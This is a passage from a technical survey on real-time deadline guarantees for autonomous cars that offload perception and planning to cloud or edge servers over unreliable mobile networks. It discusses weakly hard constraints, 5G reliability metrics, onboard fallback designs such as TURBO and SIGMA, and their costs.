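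## Real-time guarantees over a link that can fail

In a real-time system, an answer has to be on time as well as correct. Engineers have precise terms for how reliably a program meets its deadlines, but they developed most of them for processors they control, and only some apply to a mobile network.

### Kinds of deadline and kinds of guarantee

A deadline is hard if missing it once can cause a catastrophe, so engineers have to show in advance that the system will always meet it. A deadline is firm if a late answer is worthless but a rare miss does little harm. A deadline is soft if a late answer keeps some of its value, like a video frame that appears a moment late. The perception deadlines in *TURBO* are firm because a late detection has no value.

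The terms hard, firm and soft describe the consequences of a missed deadline, but a guarantee also has to limit how often misses happen. In *Weakly hard real-time systems*, Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001) noted that firm and soft systems usually miss deadlines in no predictable pattern, while most hard systems could tolerate a few misses in a known pattern. They proposed an intermediate class, weakly hard systems, which may miss deadlines only within limits that engineers specify beforehand.

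Limits on missed deadlines usually take the form of an (m, K) constraint, which allows at most m misses in any K consecutive cycles. If m is 2 and K is 10, a loop that runs ten times a second gets at least eight answers on time in any second and never misses three in a row. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking such systems, stresses that safety can still be proved under this constraint, but not under a soft deadline. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) lists other forms, including a limit on consecutive misses alone.

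A probabilistic guarantee, like the limit of one late answer in 100,000 that Parsa and colleagues use, covers only the chance of a miss.

A public mobile network cannot support a hard real-time guarantee. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023), which offloads driving networks to save energy, states that even modern wireless networks give no formal guarantee of acceptable performance, and that rare, short delays can be fatal. A weakly hard guarantee, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles, fails for the same reason. A 36-second drive through a tunnel without antennas makes a 10 Hz loop miss 360 answers in a row, which breaks every (m, K) constraint with m below 360.

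*A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) reports that the car industry has in practice adopted the weakly hard model. Engineers apply it to software on the vehicle's own computers, where they know every program that competes for the processor. In a public mobile network, nobody knows all the traffic that will compete for a cell's capacity.

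A link that can fail allows only probabilistic statements about response times. An operator or car maker can measure that 1% of answers came late on a certain road last month and use that to estimate next month's figure. The estimate is useful, but it can be wrong if a base station fails or a football crowd overloads the cell.

### Why a percentile is not a guarantee

A 10 Hz loop runs 36,000 cycles an hour, so if 1% of the answers arrive late, the car misses 360 deadlines an hour. The table shows four ways those misses could be distributed over the hour for a car travelling at 80 km/h.

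| Pattern of the 360 misses | Longest run | Distance driven during that run (m) | Chance that a miss follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten seconds | 1 | 2.2 | 0% |
| At random, each independent of the others | usually 2 | 4.4 | 1% |
| 36 outages of one second | 10 | 22 | 90% |
| One 36-second tunnel | 360 | 800 | 99.7% |

All four cars receive 99% of their answers on time. The first two could follow their last planned path through every gap with little effect on their driving. The third drives 22 metres at a time without new information about its surroundings, and the fourth needs another way to drive through a whole tunnel.

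If deadline misses are independent, they almost never form long runs. With ten deadlines per second and a 1% chance of missing each one, two misses in a row happen about 3.6 times an hour and three in a row about once in 28 hours. Ten in a row would not be expected even once in the age of the universe, but an ordinary one-second outage causes ten consecutive misses.

Engineers can measure the quantity in the last column instead of the percentile. If one late answer follows another with probability p, and p stays the same throughout a run of late answers, the average run lasts 1 / (1 − p) cycles. If p rises from 1% to 90% while the overall share of late answers stays the same, the average run becomes about ten times as long.

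### The argument that the next cycle will be on time

Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, defend using a percentile for response time. Their research car at Ulm University can offload its path planning to an edge server, and it needs a response time to calculate how much distance to keep from other vehicles. In 500 simulation runs, they put a virtual object in front of the car and timed the software's reaction. In 99% of cases the car reacted within 0.319 seconds when it planned onboard and within 0.450 seconds when it offloaded the planning.

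They accept these values as sufficient for their safety evaluation. At about 10 Hz, one cycle exceeds the figure every ten seconds on average, but the next cycle comes 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be on time.

This is right for isolated delays, because a modest safety margin can cover one extra cycle. But the next cycle is "very likely" on time only if one late answer barely raises the chance of another, as in the first two rows of the table. In an outage, a late answer is most likely followed by another. The median gap after the failed drone handovers was 2.2 seconds, or 22 cycles.

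Each run yielded one reaction time, so the measurements show how many reactions were slow but not whether slow ones would cluster in continuous driving. The 99th percentile also depends on only about the five slowest of 500 runs. Both the car and its edge server were simulated, so no run passed through a real coverage gap. Dehler and colleagues name dense traffic as a cause of slow responses. Dense traffic lasts longer than 0.1 seconds, so even delays in computing are likely to cluster.

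Besides relying on the percentile, their car keeps an onboard planner loaded and switches to it when the connection fails to meet set quality requirements. Switching took 0.096 seconds on average, or 0.054 seconds if the car had prepared for it. The weak point is the response time during the switch. If the car waited the full 0.450 seconds for a missing answer, switched, and then took its usual time to respond onboard, the total would be up to 0.865 seconds. At 50 km/h it would travel 12 metres in that time, compared with 6 metres in 0.450 seconds.

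### How many misses in a row a controller can take

Control engineers first ask whether a system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out instead of growing. Missed deadlines can make a system unstable. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes how a system can become impossible to control if misses are too frequent or too many occur in a row. It adds that allowing a few misses can sometimes improve control.

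Maggio and colleagues, who worked with the car supplier Bosch, developed a way to calculate whether a controller can tolerate a given number of consecutive misses. They describe each possible run of misses, together with the on-time answer that ends it, as a matrix that converts the deviation before the run into the deviation after it. Then they calculate how fast deviations can grow if the runs come in the worst possible order. If this growth factor, called the joint spectral radius, is below 1, every deviation eventually shrinks. If it is above 1, some order of runs makes the deviation grow without limit. The software usually finds only a lower and an upper bound for the factor, so for some run lengths it can remain unknown whether the deviations will shrink.

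They tried this on a system that falls over if left alone, like a Segway, with a controller that runs 100 times a second.

| What the controller does after a miss | Misses in a row with proven stability | Proven unstable from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last command, discards the unfinished computation | 5 | 8 |
| Repeats the last command, lets the old computation finish and skips the next | 2 | 3 |
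| Sends zero, discards the unfinished computation | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats the last command, finishes the old computation and queues a new one | 0 | 1 |

The same system tolerates between zero and five missed deadlines, depending on how the software treats late work. Seidel and colleagues point out that a lost network packet has the same effect as a computation that the software stops at its deadline. The first row therefore also describes a car that discards late remote answers, and the second resembles one that waits for an old answer before sending a new request. Discarding works better in this example because an answer based on old measurements can push the system the wrong way.

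Testing with one repeated outage pattern is not enough to show that a vehicle will remain stable. Maggio and colleagues found systems that stayed stable when every run of missed deadlines was the same length, but became unstable when shorter and longer runs alternated. A road test that simulates a regular two-second outage might not reveal this kind of failure.

Their second example is the motor of an electric steering system. If the software discards the unfinished computation after a missed deadline and sends the motor a command of zero, the motor stays stable however many deadlines the software misses. But stability here means only that the electric currents settle. If the motor receives commands of zero for two seconds, it may stay stable while the car leaves the road. In a later paper, Cervin, Maggio and a co-author argue more generally that stability cannot be the only test, and also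 examine how well a system recovers after a burst of misses.

Seidel and colleagues go further by designing the controller around the expected pattern of misses. On a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm balances upright, their controllers clearly outperformed ones designed as if every deadline would be met. But the designer has to know the worst pattern in advance. On a processor, misses usually come from short overloads, which engineers can analyse, whereas a mobile outage lasts until the car reaches coverage again.

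### What 99.999% reliability covers

5G is often advertised as 99.999% reliable. Parsa and colleagues list that figure for 5G, 99.9999% for 5G-Advanced and 99.99999% for 6G. "Reliability" here has a narrower meaning than the share of driving decisions that arrive on time, so these figures do not guarantee timely decisions.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, defines reliability as the percentage of packets delivered to a given point within the time that the service requires. A reliability figure therefore covers only on-time delivery to that point.

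Network reliability is measured per packet, but a driving request consists of many packets. Uploading features at 25 Mbps, with ten requests a second, takes about 208 packets of 1,500 bytes per request. If one packet in 100,000 is late and the late ones are independent, about one request in 480 contains a late packet, or 75 an hour. If late packets cluster, fewer requests are affected, but the affected requests are more likely to be consecutive.

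The headline figure of 99.999% also applies to small packets. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets the goals for each mobile generation, made it the minimum reliability for 5G's low-latency mode. The test case was a 32-byte message crossing the radio link within 1 ms at the edge of an urban cell. A 25 Mbps feature upload is nearly 10,000 times as large. Parsa and colleagues observe that research on vehicle links also mostly considers short safety messages, and seldom a continuous upload of sensor data.

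A reliability figure also depends on where the measurement ends. 3GPP's *Reliability KPI*, which defines how operators measure reliability, includes an indicator for downloads that covers only the hop between base station and device. It excludes the operator's core network, the link to the server and the wait for a GPU. According to a 3GPP working paper, there is a gap between the definition of reliability and the measurements available to operators.

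3GPP's *Performance requirements* lists 99.999% reliability with a delay of at most 30 ms for the wireless connection between roadside equipment, such as traffic lights, and a control centre. These values are for 10 Mbps per user over a service area of 2 km along a road. The equipment stands still, so it never changes cells. The delay is measured only to the edge of the 5G system, and a note describes the values as examples, not strict requirements.

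3GPP's availability measure separates scattered losses from a continuous gap, so a one-second outage counts against a service but a single lost packet need not. The standard gives each service a survival time, the period for which it can carry on without an expected message, which is 100 ms for the roadside link. According to 3GPP's *Performance requirements for rail-bound mass transit*, a service is unavailable when an expected message does not arrive within a time limit that is at least the maximum delay plus the survival time, here 130 ms.

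The roadside example requires 99.9999% availability, which allows about 32 seconds without service a year. One 36-second drive through a tunnel without coverage would exceed that. But the target applies only within a defined service area, so an operator could meet it and still leave the tunnel without a signal.

Even if 99.999% of cycles finished on time, from sensor reading to answer, a car running 10 cycles a second would still miss 0.36 answers an hour on average. A fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would miss 1,440 an hour if all of them were driving. A single miss does little harm, but this rate is far above the failure rates that safety standards allow for functions such as braking, so the car needs a fallback for missed answers.

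### Offload, set a timer, compute onboard

*Computation Offloading by Using Timing Unreliable Components in Real-Time Systems*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, presents a way to meet a hard deadline using hardware that offers no timing guarantee. Its "timing unreliable components" are fast processors or servers whose worst-case delay is unknown. The method can be applied to a driving loop.

1. The car prepares the data, sends the request and starts a timer.
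2. If the remote answer comes back before the timer runs out, the car uses it.
3. If the timer runs out first, the car starts an onboard computation, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call local compensation.
4. The car uses the onboard answer, which is ready by the deadline.

For this to work, the timer has to leave enough time for the slowest possible onboard run:

preparation time + timer + worst-case onboard time ≤ deadline

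This condition does not include the server's speed or the network's delay. The engineers choose the timer's value, and the other three quantities depend only on the car.

Liu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the gain from offloading with object recognition for a robot. One image takes 7 ms on average on a graphics processor and 278 ms on an ordinary laptop processor, and the deadline is 100 ms. The laptop processor is too slow for the full image but can process a smaller one in time. The robot can therefore offload the full image and process the smaller one itself if the server's result does not arrive in time. The fallback may give a worse answer, as long as it is good enough to be safe.

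A car's deadline starts when its sensors capture the scene, so it must also cover sensing and actuation. Parsa and colleagues allow 5 ms for sensing, up to 12 ms for preparing the upload and 3 ms for actuation, a total of up to 20 ms. The table shows the longest timer that still leaves enough time for the onboard model to run.

| Worst-case onboard time (ms) | Longest timer, 100 ms deadline | Longest timer, 150 ms deadline | Longest timer, 300 ms deadline |
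|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 110 | 260 |
| 40 | 40 | 90 | 240 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 120 | none | 10 | 160 |

Suppose the onboard model takes at most 40 ms and the deadline is 150 ms. The car has the image at 5 ms and finishes preparing the upload at 17 ms. If no result has come back when the timer expires at 107 ms, the onboard model starts. It finishes by 147 ms, and the command reaches the brakes by 150 ms.

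A remote answer would usually arrive before this timer runs out. The median round trip in the Copenhagen drives was 30 to 50 ms, and a mid-sized detector takes 30 ms on a data-centre GPU, so the answer would typically arrive 60 to 80 ms after sending. With a 100 ms deadline, however, the timer runs out at 40 ms, so the car would hardly ever use the remote answer.

A better onboard model takes longer to run, so the car has less time to wait for the remote server and uses fewer of its answers. The small EfficientDet detector takes 136 ms on the vehicle chip, including image preparation, which leaves no time to wait under a 150 ms deadline. The method suits a car with a fast, modest onboard model and a much better remote one.

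In the 36-second tunnel, this car's timer runs out 360 times, and each time the onboard model produces a usable answer by the deadline. The car would also meet every deadline during an hour-long outage.

The guarantee covers only timing. In the tunnel, the car relies on the small model, which may miss pedestrians. The car also responds later than necessary, because the onboard result reaches the brakes after 150 ms, compared with 48 ms in a car that never offloads. At 80 km/h, that delay adds 2.3 metres of travel in every cycle, so the software should stop waiting for the server for a while after several recent timeouts.

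### What the theorems assume

An onboard computer runs many programs at once, and a compensation can start just when another program needs the processor. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove a condition for this case. Under it, every task meets its deadline if

sum over offloaded tasks of (preparation + onboard time) / (deadline − timer) + sum over all other tasks of (computing time / period) ≤ 1

Each fraction is the largest share of the processor that a task can need, and the condition holds if these shares total no more than the whole processor. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still meet its deadlines, though without a proof that it will.

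Suppose the detector needs 12 ms of preparation and 40 ms to run onboard, and must finish within 100 ms of the image being ready. If nothing else uses the processor, the detector can wait 48 ms for the remote answer. If a lane tracker also takes 10 ms in every 50, the detector can use at most four fifths of the processor. Its 52 ms of work then needs at least 65 ms, which cuts the wait to 35 ms.

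The proof also gives a way to schedule the work. The processor always runs the job with the nearest deadline, and the detector's preparation gets an early deadline in proportion to its share of the work. Here that deadline is 15 ms. The timer then runs out by 50 ms, which leaves 50 ms for the 40 ms compensation and one 10 ms run of the lane tracker. Without the early deadline, preparation could run near the end of the period and leave no time for compensation.

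A car only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. Engineers must know the worst-case execution time of every task on the onboard processor. The tasks must be independent, and the processor must be able to interrupt any of them at any moment. A task may start again only after its deadline has passed.

Driving software breaks several of these assumptions. Its tasks are not independent, because the planner cannot start until the detector has finished. If a loop starts every 100 ms with a 150 ms deadline, one round can still be running when the next begins. A GPU often has to finish a piece of work before it can switch to another. Engineers can adapt the analysis to these cases, and they must do so rather than simply insert measured averages into the formula.

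The worst-case time is the hardest assumption to justify. Liu, Chen and colleagues count ordinary GPUs among the unreliable components because manufacturers reveal too little about how they work for anyone to calculate a useful worst case. Most cars' onboard neural networks run on such chips. In the braking study by Sharma and colleagues, the vehicle chip slowed down sharply when other programs shared it. A fallback that takes 40 ms on an otherwise idle chip and 120 ms on a busy one has to count as 120 ms, and the proof holds only if the fallback never takes longer than that.

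Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the method with a client on a wireless network and a GPU server that ran four image-processing tasks. The tasks met their deadlines even when the server was too busy to return many answers, but those deadlines were 1.8 and 2 seconds, far longer than a driving loop's. In simulations, wrong estimates of the server's speed made the software choose poor timers and lose some of the benefit, but the compensation still ensured that tasks met their deadlines.

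Earlier work tried to guarantee response times on the server's side. In *Computation Offloading for Frame-Based Real-Time Tasks with Resource Reservation Servers*, Toma and Chen reserve a share of the server for each client. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this works only if both the server and the communication channel are predictable. Network slicing has the same limitation wherever the signal fails.

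*Offloading Safety- and Mission-Critical Tasks via Unreliable Connections*, by Schönberger, von der Brüggen and colleagues, deals with what happens after a timer runs out. It divides tasks into critical ones, which must always meet their deadlines, and non-critical ones. If even one answer is missing, the system gives up on every critical request still waiting for an answer, computes those onboard, and temporarily stops offloading critical tasks.

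To make room for the extra onboard work, non-critical tasks lose their guarantee of meeting deadlines. Under one protocol, they all run onboard and may finish late. Under the other, the system keeps offloading them and drops any whose result does not arrive. For both protocols, Schönberger and colleagues give a condition and prove that it guarantees every critical task meets its deadline. The proof covers a single processor on which each task has a fixed priority, and again assumes known worst-case times and independent tasks that can be interrupted at any time.

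The system resumes offloading once the onboard processor has caught up with its work, whether or not the connection has recovered. In a tunnel, it would repeatedly try to offload, fail and switch back. The critical tasks would still finish on time because the proof allows for repeated switches, but the non-critical ones could suffer until the car leaves the tunnel. A better rule for a car would also require a sign that the connection has recovered.

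In simulations with randomly generated tasks, nearly all task sets passed the test for the first protocol when normal operation used up to about 20% of the processor, and for the second up to about 40%. Pass rates fell at higher loads, reaching zero near 70% for the first protocol and 95% for the second. The guarantee therefore requires keeping much of the onboard processor free for work that it does only when the network fails, which weakens the cost argument for offloading.

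In these simulations, the chance that a request failed depended only on how long the system waited for it, so they included no lasting outages like those in a tunnel. This makes them less reliable for predicting how much time a car would spend in fallback. The theorems hold for any pattern of failures, including lasting outages.

Odema and colleagues likewise assume that the vehicle always has adequate computing power of its own. In all these designs, the proof that an answer will arrive in time depends on the onboard computer. The connection determines how often the car gets the better remote answer instead. A car whose connection works 99% of the time gets the remote answer up to 99% of the time, and otherwise drives as well as its onboard model can.

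## Running an onboard model in parallel with the remote one

If the car starts both models at the same moment, it can wait for the remote answer until the deadline, because the onboard answer is ready if nothing comes back. If it starts the onboard model only when a timer runs out, it has little time to wait, because it must leave enough time for that model to run. Starting both together means the onboard model has to run in every cycle, even when the car discards its answer.

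### Three ways to use an unreliable cloud

*Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Schafhalter, Kalra et al., 2023) proposed running an onboard model in parallel with the remote one for self-driving cars. Existing software for running robot programs in the cloud had no ready-made way to fall back on the robot's own computer.

1. The car starts its onboard model and sends the image to one or more cloud models, with a timer for each request. It skips the request if too much data is already waiting to go out.
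2. If the onboard model finishes first, the software holds its answer back while a better one may still arrive.
3. If a cloud answer arrives before its timer runs out, the software uses it and drops the onboard one.
4. If the timer runs out, the software uses the best answer it has and discards any that arrive later.

Holding back the onboard answer while waiting for the remote one delays the car's response whenever the network fails. Schafhalter and colleagues tested an onboard detector that took 302 ms, so with a 500 ms deadline the car would wait another 198 ms and travel 3.6 metres in that time at 18 m/s. The deadline therefore has to be close to the onboard model's running time. The researchers leave calculating deadlines to later research.

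Researchers have tested three uses for the cloud in the CARLA simulator, one of which is to run a more accurate model. In that test, a car drove towards a motorcycle that had stopped at the end of a traffic jam, and oncoming vehicles left no room to swerve. The car braked once the detector had found the motorcycle in three images in a row. At 22 m/s, it avoided a crash only if the larger detector in the cloud answered quickly. When that detector ran onboard instead, its answer came 222 ms later than it did through the cloud at a typical network delay, and the car crashed.

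A car that relied only on the cloud did worse than the onboard system when the network was slow, for example at 18 m/s with a 3-second response time. Schafhalter and colleagues measured delays this long over 5G on a San Francisco route that Waymo and Cruise robotaxis used at the time. The median round trip was 68 ms, but one message in ten took at least 336 ms and one in a hundred at least 3 seconds.

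The cloud can also share positions between vehicles. In one test, a vehicle ran a red light and came into view too late for either the onboard or the cloud detector to prevent a collision. A car that received the other vehicle's position through the cloud braked in time. This works only if the other vehicle reports its position, and many vehicles that run red lights would not.

Finally, the cloud can plan for unlikely events in advance. In one case, a pedestrian stepped into the road 10 metres ahead of the car, and the car's own planner took 500 ms to respond. When the car had already stored a plan from the cloud for this event, it responded in 400 ms and swerved clear. Unlike a remote detection, a stored plan is also available during an outage, but it goes out of date as the scene changes.

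These scenarios show that each use can prevent a particular crash, but not how often such situations arise or how often the connection would be working when they do.

### How TURBO divides the bandwidth

In the 2023 system, engineers decide which data to upload. TURBO, from some of the same researchers, makes that choice while the car is driving. Schafhalter and colleagues treat object detection on each camera as a separate service, and motion prediction as another. Every service has an onboard model that always runs and several cloud models whose output could replace the onboard model's.

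TURBO values a cloud answer at the model's average accuracy if it arrives by the deadline and at zero if it is late. Plotted against bandwidth, this value is a step. Below a certain bandwidth the model is worthless, and above it extra bandwidth adds nothing. The step lies at

minimum bandwidth = input size / (deadline − computing time − round-trip time)

Running a detector remotely can demand a lot of the network. With ED4, a mid-sized EfficientDet detector, the input is 25.2 megabits if the car prepares the image itself. Preparation takes 25 ms on the vehicle chip and inference takes 30 ms on a data-centre GPU, so a 150 ms deadline leaves 95 ms for network communication.

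| Round-trip time (ms) | Time left for the upload (ms) | Minimum bandwidth (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 336 |
| 40 | 55 | 458 |
| 60 | 35 | 720 |
| 80 | 15 | 1,680 |
| 95 or more | none | impossible |

Ten such images a second add up to 252 Mbps, and any bandwidth above that serves only to deliver each image faster. At a 60 ms round trip, the camera would use its reserved 720 Mbps for only 35 ms in every 100, with the bandwidth idle between uploads. Schafhalter and colleagues acknowledge that TURBO does not reorder uploads to fill these gaps.

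No ordinary mobile connection offers 336 Mbps of uplink to one car, so TURBO depends on compression. It can prepare the image in the car or in the cloud, and compress it without loss or at one of four JPEG quality levels. Together with the four cloud detectors, this gives 34 remote options for each camera. A compressed image from the road test was only 19 kilobytes. With ED4's timings and a 60 ms round trip, sending it needs about 4 Mbps, before allowing for the time to compress and unpack it. JPEG compression also reduces accuracy somewhat.

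The car then has to share its bandwidth among the services. TURBO picks one option for each, which may be the onboard model, so as to

maximise the sum of the accuracies, subject to: sum of the minimum bandwidths ≤ available bandwidth

This is an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices. Solving it on the car took 14 ms on average and 23 ms at most, and TURBO solves it again every 500 ms with new estimates of bandwidth and round-trip time. The connection can change several times between estimates. When it does, requests miss their deadline and the car uses its onboard answers.

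Motion prediction is usually the first service to benefit from the cloud model, because its input is only a list of road users' past positions, which takes up at most about 146 kilobits in 99% of cases. The cloud model scores 0.40 in mean average precision on this task, compared with 0.22 for the onboard model. Camera services also benefit as bandwidth grows.

### TURBO in simulation and on the road

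Schafhalter and colleagues simulated TURBO by replaying recordings from Waymo's public dataset, which has five camera views, and assuming a 20 ms round trip. TURBO raised average accuracy across the six services by up to 15.6 percentage points over the onboard models alone. At 150 Mbps, the gain was about 10 points.

Much of this came from how TURBO shares bandwidth. When the simulated car instead offered one large uncompressed cloud model for each service and split the bandwidth equally, motion prediction improved, but the cameras gained nothing until the connection reached well over 2 gigabits per second. Below that speed, each camera's share was too small to meet its deadline.

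Schafhalter and colleagues describe 150 Mbps as within the normal range of 5G. But in the remote-driving study mentioned earlier, the commercial measurements of upload speed were below 40 Mbps nine times out of ten, so most cars would be well below that point on the curve. The recordings also cannot react to the car's decisions, so the simulation measures how well the models recognise and predict, and any effect on crashes remains an inference.

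For the road test, the group fitted a Ford Explorer with three webcams, a T-Mobile hotspot and a laptop, and rented an H100 GPU in a data centre 600 miles away. They drove for two hours on freeways and neighbourhood streets in a medium-sized American city. A person did all the driving, and TURBO only processed the images.

The network was much worse than in the simulation, and the group suspects a fault in its antenna setup. Bandwidth ranged from 0.80 Mbps at the 5th percentile to 55.86 Mbps at the 95th, and round trips took from 60 ms to hundreds of milliseconds. In one five-minute period with a good connection, 88% of requests returned successfully. The front camera got a better model's answer 76% of the time, the left camera 86% and the right camera never. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 points.

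The accuracy gain on the best stretch of the drive was about a quarter of the largest gain in simulation. When the signal was poor, the software kept running on the onboard model's outputs and met the deadline, as designed. The drive therefore supports TURBO's claim about falling back much better than its claim about accuracy.

### Can a remote answer make driving worse?

Schafhalter and colleagues write that trying the remote model is "strictly better" than using only the onboard one, because the onboard answer is always available as a minimum. *Managing Bandwidth*, the earlier paper behind TURBO, extends this to safety. The claim holds for average accuracy, which TURBO optimises. A service never gets less than the onboard model's average accuracy, as long as uploading does not slow the onboard model down. Preparing ED4's input takes 25 ms of processor time per camera, so engineers would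 have to test whether it does.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of collision risk because missing a parked car on the far side of the road can lower the score as much as missing a child directly in front of the vehicle. A model with higher average accuracy can still do worse on an image where an error could cause a collision.

In the road test, TURBO gave the right-hand camera no remote answers because it sees fewer cars in a country that drives on the right, so a better detector adds less to the average. But that camera also faces the nearest pavement, where pedestrians step off the kerb. TURBO lets engineers give some services more weight, and Schafhalter and colleagues say engineers need to choose the weights carefully, perhaps using simulation. Their own tests weighted all services equally.

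Switching between two models creates a further problem because driving software judges objects over several images. Suppose the car brakes only after detecting an obstacle in three images in a row, as in the motorcycle test, and the onboard model always detects a certain object but the remote model misses it. If 88% of the remote answers arrive, the software uses the onboard detection in only 12% of cycles and almost never gets three in a row. As long as the connection stayed good, the car would ignore an object that it would have braked for using the onboard model alone.

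In the opposite case, where only the remote model detects the object, missing answers reduce the benefit. If 88% of answers arrive and the failures are random, getting three in a row takes 3.9 images on average. If only half arrive, it takes 14 images, or 1.4 seconds at ten images a second.

The two models may also place the same object differently. If their estimates of a parked car's position differ by 30 cm and the software switches models between images taken 0.1 seconds apart, the car appears to move at 3 m/s. Tracking software smooths out some of this, but engineers tune it to the errors of a particular detector.

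One remedy is to let the remote model add obstacles but never remove one that the onboard model has found. The car would then miss fewer objects but brake for more false alarms, and engineers would have to test whether the extra braking is acceptable. TURBO instead uses either the onboard answer or the remote one.

The most serious objection is that engineers may set the car's speed to suit the better remote model, leaving it too fast for the onboard one if the connection fails. Suppose the onboard detector recognises a stopped vehicle from 60 metres and the remote one from 80 metres, about the lead that Sharma and colleagues measured in their braking study. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time from about 92 km/h using the onboard detector and about 108 km/h using the remote one. If it is driving at 108 km/h when the connection fails, it detects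 the vehicle at 60 metres and hits it at about 60 km/h. Without the remote model, it would have been driving at 92 km/h and would have stopped in time.

An onboard fallback protects the car only if the car drives no more aggressively than the onboard model can safely handle. Fleet operators would have a reason to exceed this limit, since faster trips earn more money. They could also exceed it by accident. A fleet with a good connection 99% of the time will collect nearly all its safety statistics, and tune nearly all its planner settings, while the remote model is working. Its safety record would look excellent but would contain little evidence about how the cars drive during the other 1%.

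If engineers keep to the rule, the remote model can still help by detecting things that the onboard model misses, but it cannot make the trip faster.

### What the fallback does to the savings

The financial case for offloading depends on removing hardware from the car, but a parallel onboard model needs that hardware. Schafhalter and colleagues acknowledge in TURBO's appendix that cars still need their own GPUs. They estimate the remote cost at $5.27 per hour of driving, up from $3.88 in *Managing Bandwidth* because the car sends twice as much data. Both estimates assume the same low data price. For a car that drives an hour a day, the remote cost would be about $1,900 a year on top of the onboard computer, or about $13,200 at American consumer prices for mobile data. Sharing GPUs between cars and buying data wholesale would lower both figures.

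The design does not save battery power either, because the onboard model runs in every cycle.

Parsa and colleagues consider the cloud worthwhile if its yearly cost per vehicle is lower than the cost of the onboard hardware it replaces. The table uses their 2026 prices for a car that uploads features, then subtracts $400 a year for a computer that can run their compact network as a fallback.

| Remote model | Full onboard hardware ($ per year) | Hardware saved by uploading features ($ per year) | Left after paying for the fallback ($ per year) |
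|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network | 400 | 325 | −75 |
| Vision-language model | 1,000 | 817 | 417 |
| Vision-language-action model | 8,500 | 6,942 | 6,542 |

The last column does not yet subtract cloud costs. For the compact network, the fallback is the same model as the remote one, so offloading loses money even before data charges. For the vision-language-action model, the fallback reduces the saving only slightly.

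When the remote model is large, running a compact model onboard as well gives up little of the savings, but the gap in ability between the two is also widest. The onboard model is an adequate fallback only if it can drive acceptably on its own, and in that case the buyer has to decide whether the remote model's somewhat better driving is worth the yearly fee.

A stronger fallback narrows the gap with the remote model, and putting the $1,000 computer for the mid-sized model in the car would still leave about $5,900 of the saving. However, a manufacturer can also distil the large model into the mid-sized one, and the remote model adds less as the copy gets closer to the original.

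Parsa and colleagues would accept the scene-query split as a minimum fallback, but it saves only about $280 of the $8,500 for the large model and still leaves the car unable to make driving decisions during an outage.

The conflict disappears if the car already has an onboard computer. Owners of older automated vehicles have paid for a fallback that was good enough when their cars were approved, and Schafhalter and colleagues point out that remote inference could give these cars newer neural networks without a hardware upgrade. Using remote inference this way seems a sounder business case than building new cars with less computing power.

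### A large remote model that advises a small onboard one

Very large driving models are also the least likely to answer within 100 ms. Fast-slow designs don't require the large model to meet that deadline. A small onboard model drives in every cycle, and the large model advises it every second or every few seconds.

An early version is EC-Drive, which Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*. Small language models in the vehicle process routine data, and the car uploads only unusual data, such as new kinds of obstacles, to GPT-4 in the cloud. The large model's answer is always somewhat out of date when it arrives, and later designs do more to account for this.

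*edgeVLM* (2025) adds a large cloud model's late answers to the context that a small model reads before its next answer, so answers that arrive too late to use directly still help. In *ETA* (2025), the large model processes an earlier image, and another network forecasts what its features would look like now. A small model processes the current image to catch changes that are hard to forecast, such as a traffic light turning red or a pedestrian appearing. In the driving model that Li and colleagues tested at 20 commands a second, the fast part reads the context the slow part stored most recently, so it never waits for the slow part.

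SWIFT gives the clearest measurement of the benefit of this separation. On the NAVSIM planning benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the small network waits for the large one. Not waiting cut the time per decision from 928 to 198 ms. SWIFT scored 94.1 and the waiting version scored 93.9, even though the large model's context in SWIFT was 1.0 to 1.5 seconds old.

ETA, SWIFT and the model by Li and colleagues have no mobile network between their two parts. Wang and colleagues trained SWIFT for context of only two ages, so the benchmark does not show how it would handle context that is 36 seconds old at the end of a tunnel. A remote version would need a rule for deciding when old context is worse than no context.

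SIGMA, the system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sends a request to the cloud only if the answer is likely to change the car's path. When the onboard detection of an object is uncertain, SIGMA runs the planner on several plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much better the path would be if the uncertainty were resolved. It contacts the cloud only if this improvement is large enough to justify the request and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

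The cloud returns a suggested path, and the onboard planner follows it only if it arrives before the deadline, fits the car's current position, stays on the drivable road and allows a feasible plan. Otherwise the car keeps its own path. In both cases, the onboard planner calculates the steering and throttle commands 20 times a second.

In a simulated test on a 110-metre course with traffic cones, a barrier and a rubbish bin that the onboard detector had never seen, the car took 25.9 seconds without the cloud, 24.1 seconds with a cloud request every 5 seconds, and 22.4 seconds with SIGMA. SIGMA made two requests, compared with four at the fixed interval. The onboard planner treated the unknown objects as obstacles and took a longer way around them, so losing the cloud in this test would have slowed the car down.

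The weak point is that the onboard model decides when to query the remote one. In a test with unfamiliar types of objects, it marked 61% of its detections of them as uncertain. The other 39% would not have triggered a query. Nor would a small onboard model send a query about objects it gets wrong with high confidence or fails to detect.

*Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar division of work over a poor network. The car uses a small onboard vision-language model and a fast object detector to rate the scene's urgency. It asks GPT-5 mini in the cloud for advice when the urgency rises, every 3 seconds while a hazard persists, and at least every 10 seconds otherwise. GPT-5 mini recommends a manoeuvre, and onboard software decides whether to carry it out.

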